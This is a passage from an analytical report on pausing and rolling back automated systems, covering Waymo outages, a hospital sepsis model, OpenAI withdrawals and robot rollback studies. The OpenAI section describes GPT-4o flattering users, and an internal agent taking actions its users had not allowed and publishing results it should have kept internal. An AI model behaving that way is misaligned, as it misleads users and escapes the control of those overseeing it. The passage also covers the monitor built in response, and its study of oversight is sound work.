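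Novelty is only part of the explanation, although Waymo called the situation a "novel challenge". Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. SFMTA objected that everyone knows large power cuts will happen, whatever a company calls them. Waymo admitted that it had set up the confirmation requests in its early days and was only now adapting them to the size of its fleet. A rare event set off the failures, and too little capacity to answer requests seems to have turned them into gridlock. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, the number outsiders would most need to check this explanation.

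Waymo's remedies fit that explanation. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which is similar to the support agent's weekly count of flags but much faster. On 20 December, such an alert might have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension.

### Pausing for floods

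Waymo's problems with flooded roads began on 20 April 2026, when an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The incident led to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator that covers 3,791 vehicles. A better novelty detector would not have helped, because the car detected the water but responded wrongly.

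On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was possible, and it began work on a permanent fix. It did not roll back to older software, which would presumably have made the same mistake.

These restrictions depended on knowing that a flood was likely. In May, a downpour in Atlanta trapped another empty car before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo told AJC (2026) that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. AP's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* reported that the company then suspended service in both places, with more storms on the way.

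Two pauses in San Francisco in November 2026 are worth comparing because the city and the hazard were the same and only the timing differed. On the morning of 18 November, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped at about 10:20 in one of the few lanes still usable. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger had been in a car for an hour and a half. The car had pulled over about ten times, and he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff.

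Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service at around 11 am on Nov. 18, 2026. It had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents. These precautions were not enough to keep cars from stalling in traffic.

Five days later, at 4 am on 23 November, Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service, citing official safety advice and forecasts of severe storms and very high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Waymo said it was acting "proactively", but the mayor said it had "agreed" to pause (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026), so some of the pressure may have come from the city. The pause had no end date (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

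Acting on a forecast lets an operator keep its cars in the depot at 4 am, while the streets are dry, whereas at 11 am on 18 November some of the cars were already stuck. The drawback is that customers lose their rides whether or not the streets flood, in this case during the week of Thanksgiving. That loss mattered less than usual because the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. Under the cost-benefit rule, suspending service was also justified at a fairly low probability of flooding, because a stalled car can hold up an ambulance.

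The other drawback of pausing on a forecast is that it provides almost no evidence. Waymo learned from the failures of 18 November where and how its cars got stuck, but nobody will know how many would have stalled on 23 November. A company that pauses for every storm can't find out whether its permanent fix works. It could learn something by sending out a few cars with human drivers ready to take over.

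Forecasts also help only if they come before the hazard. Waymo had used one successfully before, when it paused service in San Francisco after a flash flood warning in December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In Atlanta, flooding began before the warning. Some hazards, such as substation fires, have no published forecasts.

There is little evidence that unfamiliarity stopped the cars on 18 November. Floods are rare in San Francisco, but they are also difficult for everyone, and firefighters rescued two people stranded in cars that same morning. The car on Oak Street stopped in front of the water, which is safer than driving into it, but it stopped in a bad place. To separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, Waymo would have to compare its cars with human drivers on the same flooded streets, or with cars trained on many more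 floods.

A regulator can also withdraw part of a service. Earlier in November, California temporarily barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it kept its city service running.

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert that used a model developed by Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records. The pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever was likely to mean, and the model was raising spurious alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, described it in a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

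This case involved both novel inputs and concept shift. The model's training data included no patients with COVID-19, and a fever that had once suggested a bacterial infection now often had another cause. An earlier version of the model would have been no better, since it too would have learned from pre-pandemic patients, and the hospital fell back on its own doctors and nurses.

In a 2021 *JAMA Network Open* study, Andrew Wong and colleagues measured the change in alerts at 24 US hospitals. After the pandemic arrived, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

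Part of that increase could have come from a different mix of familiar patients, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and sent healthier people home. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to about 14%, and the total number of alerts would have stayed the same. The rest of the increase must have come from the new patients, or from sicker patients of a familiar kind. A fault in one hospital's computers is also unlikely to explain a rise across 24 hospitals.

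Some of the additional alerts may have been right, however, because many patients with COVID-19 were dangerously ill. The counts show that the inputs changed and that staff had far more alerts to deal with, but they don't show how much less accurate the model became.

The hospital probably lost little by switching the model off. In a separate evaluation, Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 stays at the same hospital from before the pandemic. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and about seven in eight of all flagged patients did not have sepsis. A model this weak is easier to withdraw than one that doctors depend on.

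The law leaves most such decisions to judgement, but it requires manufacturers to monitor their devices for problems. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must collect data on a device throughout its use, correct, withdraw or recall it if it no longer meets the requirements, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. It must also report a statistically significant increase in lesser incidents if this could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks, which comes close to a legal duty to detect a rising failure rate. US rules concentrate on particular events. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. If the manufacturer corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk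 to health, it must report this within 10 working days, and the FDA can order a recall if the danger is serious enough. Neither system sets a general level of accuracy below which a manufacturer must switch a model off, and some software that only advises clinicians falls outside the US definition of a device. The EU's AI Act is due to require users such as hospitals to suspend a high-risk system they believe has become dangerous, but its rules for medical devices do not yet apply.

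### Two withdrawals at OpenAI

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The company finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday, user complaints had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has also withdrawn another model because of failures that its tests had missed.

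This failure came from a change in the model rather than from novel requests. People were asking ChatGPT much the same things that weekend as the week before, and its answers changed when the model did. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. A rollback suited this case well because the old model still worked on current requests, so the company lost only whatever the update had improved.

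The other case is less clear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. Staff with limited, monitored access noticed that, to finish a task, the model sometimes took actions its users had not allowed. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, then restored it in limited form several weeks before publishing the account.

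OpenAI does not say how much research it lost because of the pause. The failures also did some permanent harm, because the model had published some results it should have kept internal. OpenAI took down the posting quickly, but other people had already read it and used the method in their own work.

During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and gave users a better view of what it was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of one action at a time. If the monitor detects signs of trouble, it pauses the session, and the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often.

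OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company published no rates, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. The test also used failures OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle new ones. OpenAI reports no serious failure of the safeguards since it restored access, but that covers only a few weeks of limited use.

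Actual use differed from the tests, which makes this a distribution shift by definition, but the difference may have been mostly in how long the model worked rather than in what people asked it to do. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them on this kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. That resembles the decline of agents with long histories more than a response to unfamiliar requests. However, OpenAI changed the model, the monitoring and the users' tools together, so the later improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

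### Automatic rollback in simulated robots

People made the decision in all of these cases, and it took them 55 minutes in the blackout and a weekend with GPT-4o. Software could decide faster, and a research group has tested this on simulated robots, where a wrong decision harms nobody.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm new versions of its skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects, some deliberately faulty. When the robot adopted every new version at once, its final task success rate was 72.9%, but it had activated an unsafe version in 60% of the final-round runs. With checks before each upgrade and monitoring afterwards, the success rate was 67.4% and the robot activated no unsafe versions.

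In another test, the researchers activated an upgraded skill and then disturbed the robot's work by corrupting its observations, adding delays or changing the objects it had to handle. Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of these cases. Of all the evidence, this test comes closest to a rollback in response to distribution shift, but the figure does not show how often rollback fixes problems caused by novelty, since restoring an old skill does not repair a camera or bring back the old objects. The same group notes in a second paper that an earlier version may no longer suit an environment that has changed since that version was trained.

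*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably a rollback trigger detects a bad version. A two-armed robot had to fit a peg into a hole. In each of four runs, the researchers replaced three newly trained versions with damaged ones. The software restored the previous version whenever performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

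The trigger caught nine of the twelve damaged versions and raised no false alarms. It caught every damaged version in three runs but missed all three in the fourth, because the drops in performance there stayed within the permitted 15%. An operator with a single robot could therefore have seen the trigger catch every damaged version or none. The trigger was designed to ignore smaller losses, and it did not fire in any run when the researchers added milder damage that reduced performance by less than 15%.

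Rollback did not shorten the recovery either. Performance returned to normal after about one more round of training, whether or not the software restored the old version. A frozen model gets no further training, so it could not recover this way. Testing each new version before release worked better. The test rejected all twelve damaged versions, although the researchers had made the damage large enough that this was almost certain. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, though some of those rejections may have been correct.

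The paper also reports that a shield meant to block dangerous actions removed at least 98% of rule violations on five of six tasks, but only by cancelling the robot's actions altogether, so the robot completed nothing. The shield had looked almost perfect because the researchers had recorded violations but not whether the robot succeeded. Similarly, a suspended taxi service has no stalled taxis, so the number of failures during a pause doesn't show whether the pause was worthwhile.

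A trigger like the robot's would be nearly useless for the support agent, whose success rate falls only from 98.8% to 97.9% over the year, far less than 15%. The company could instead set the trigger to fire when weekly failures were 15% above the median of the last three weeks. But failures grow by fewer than two a week, so the median would rise with them, and on average they would never be more than about 3% above it. Only chance variation would set off the trigger. If the company compared each week with the 118 failures at launch, average failures would be more than 15% above that number after about ten weeks.
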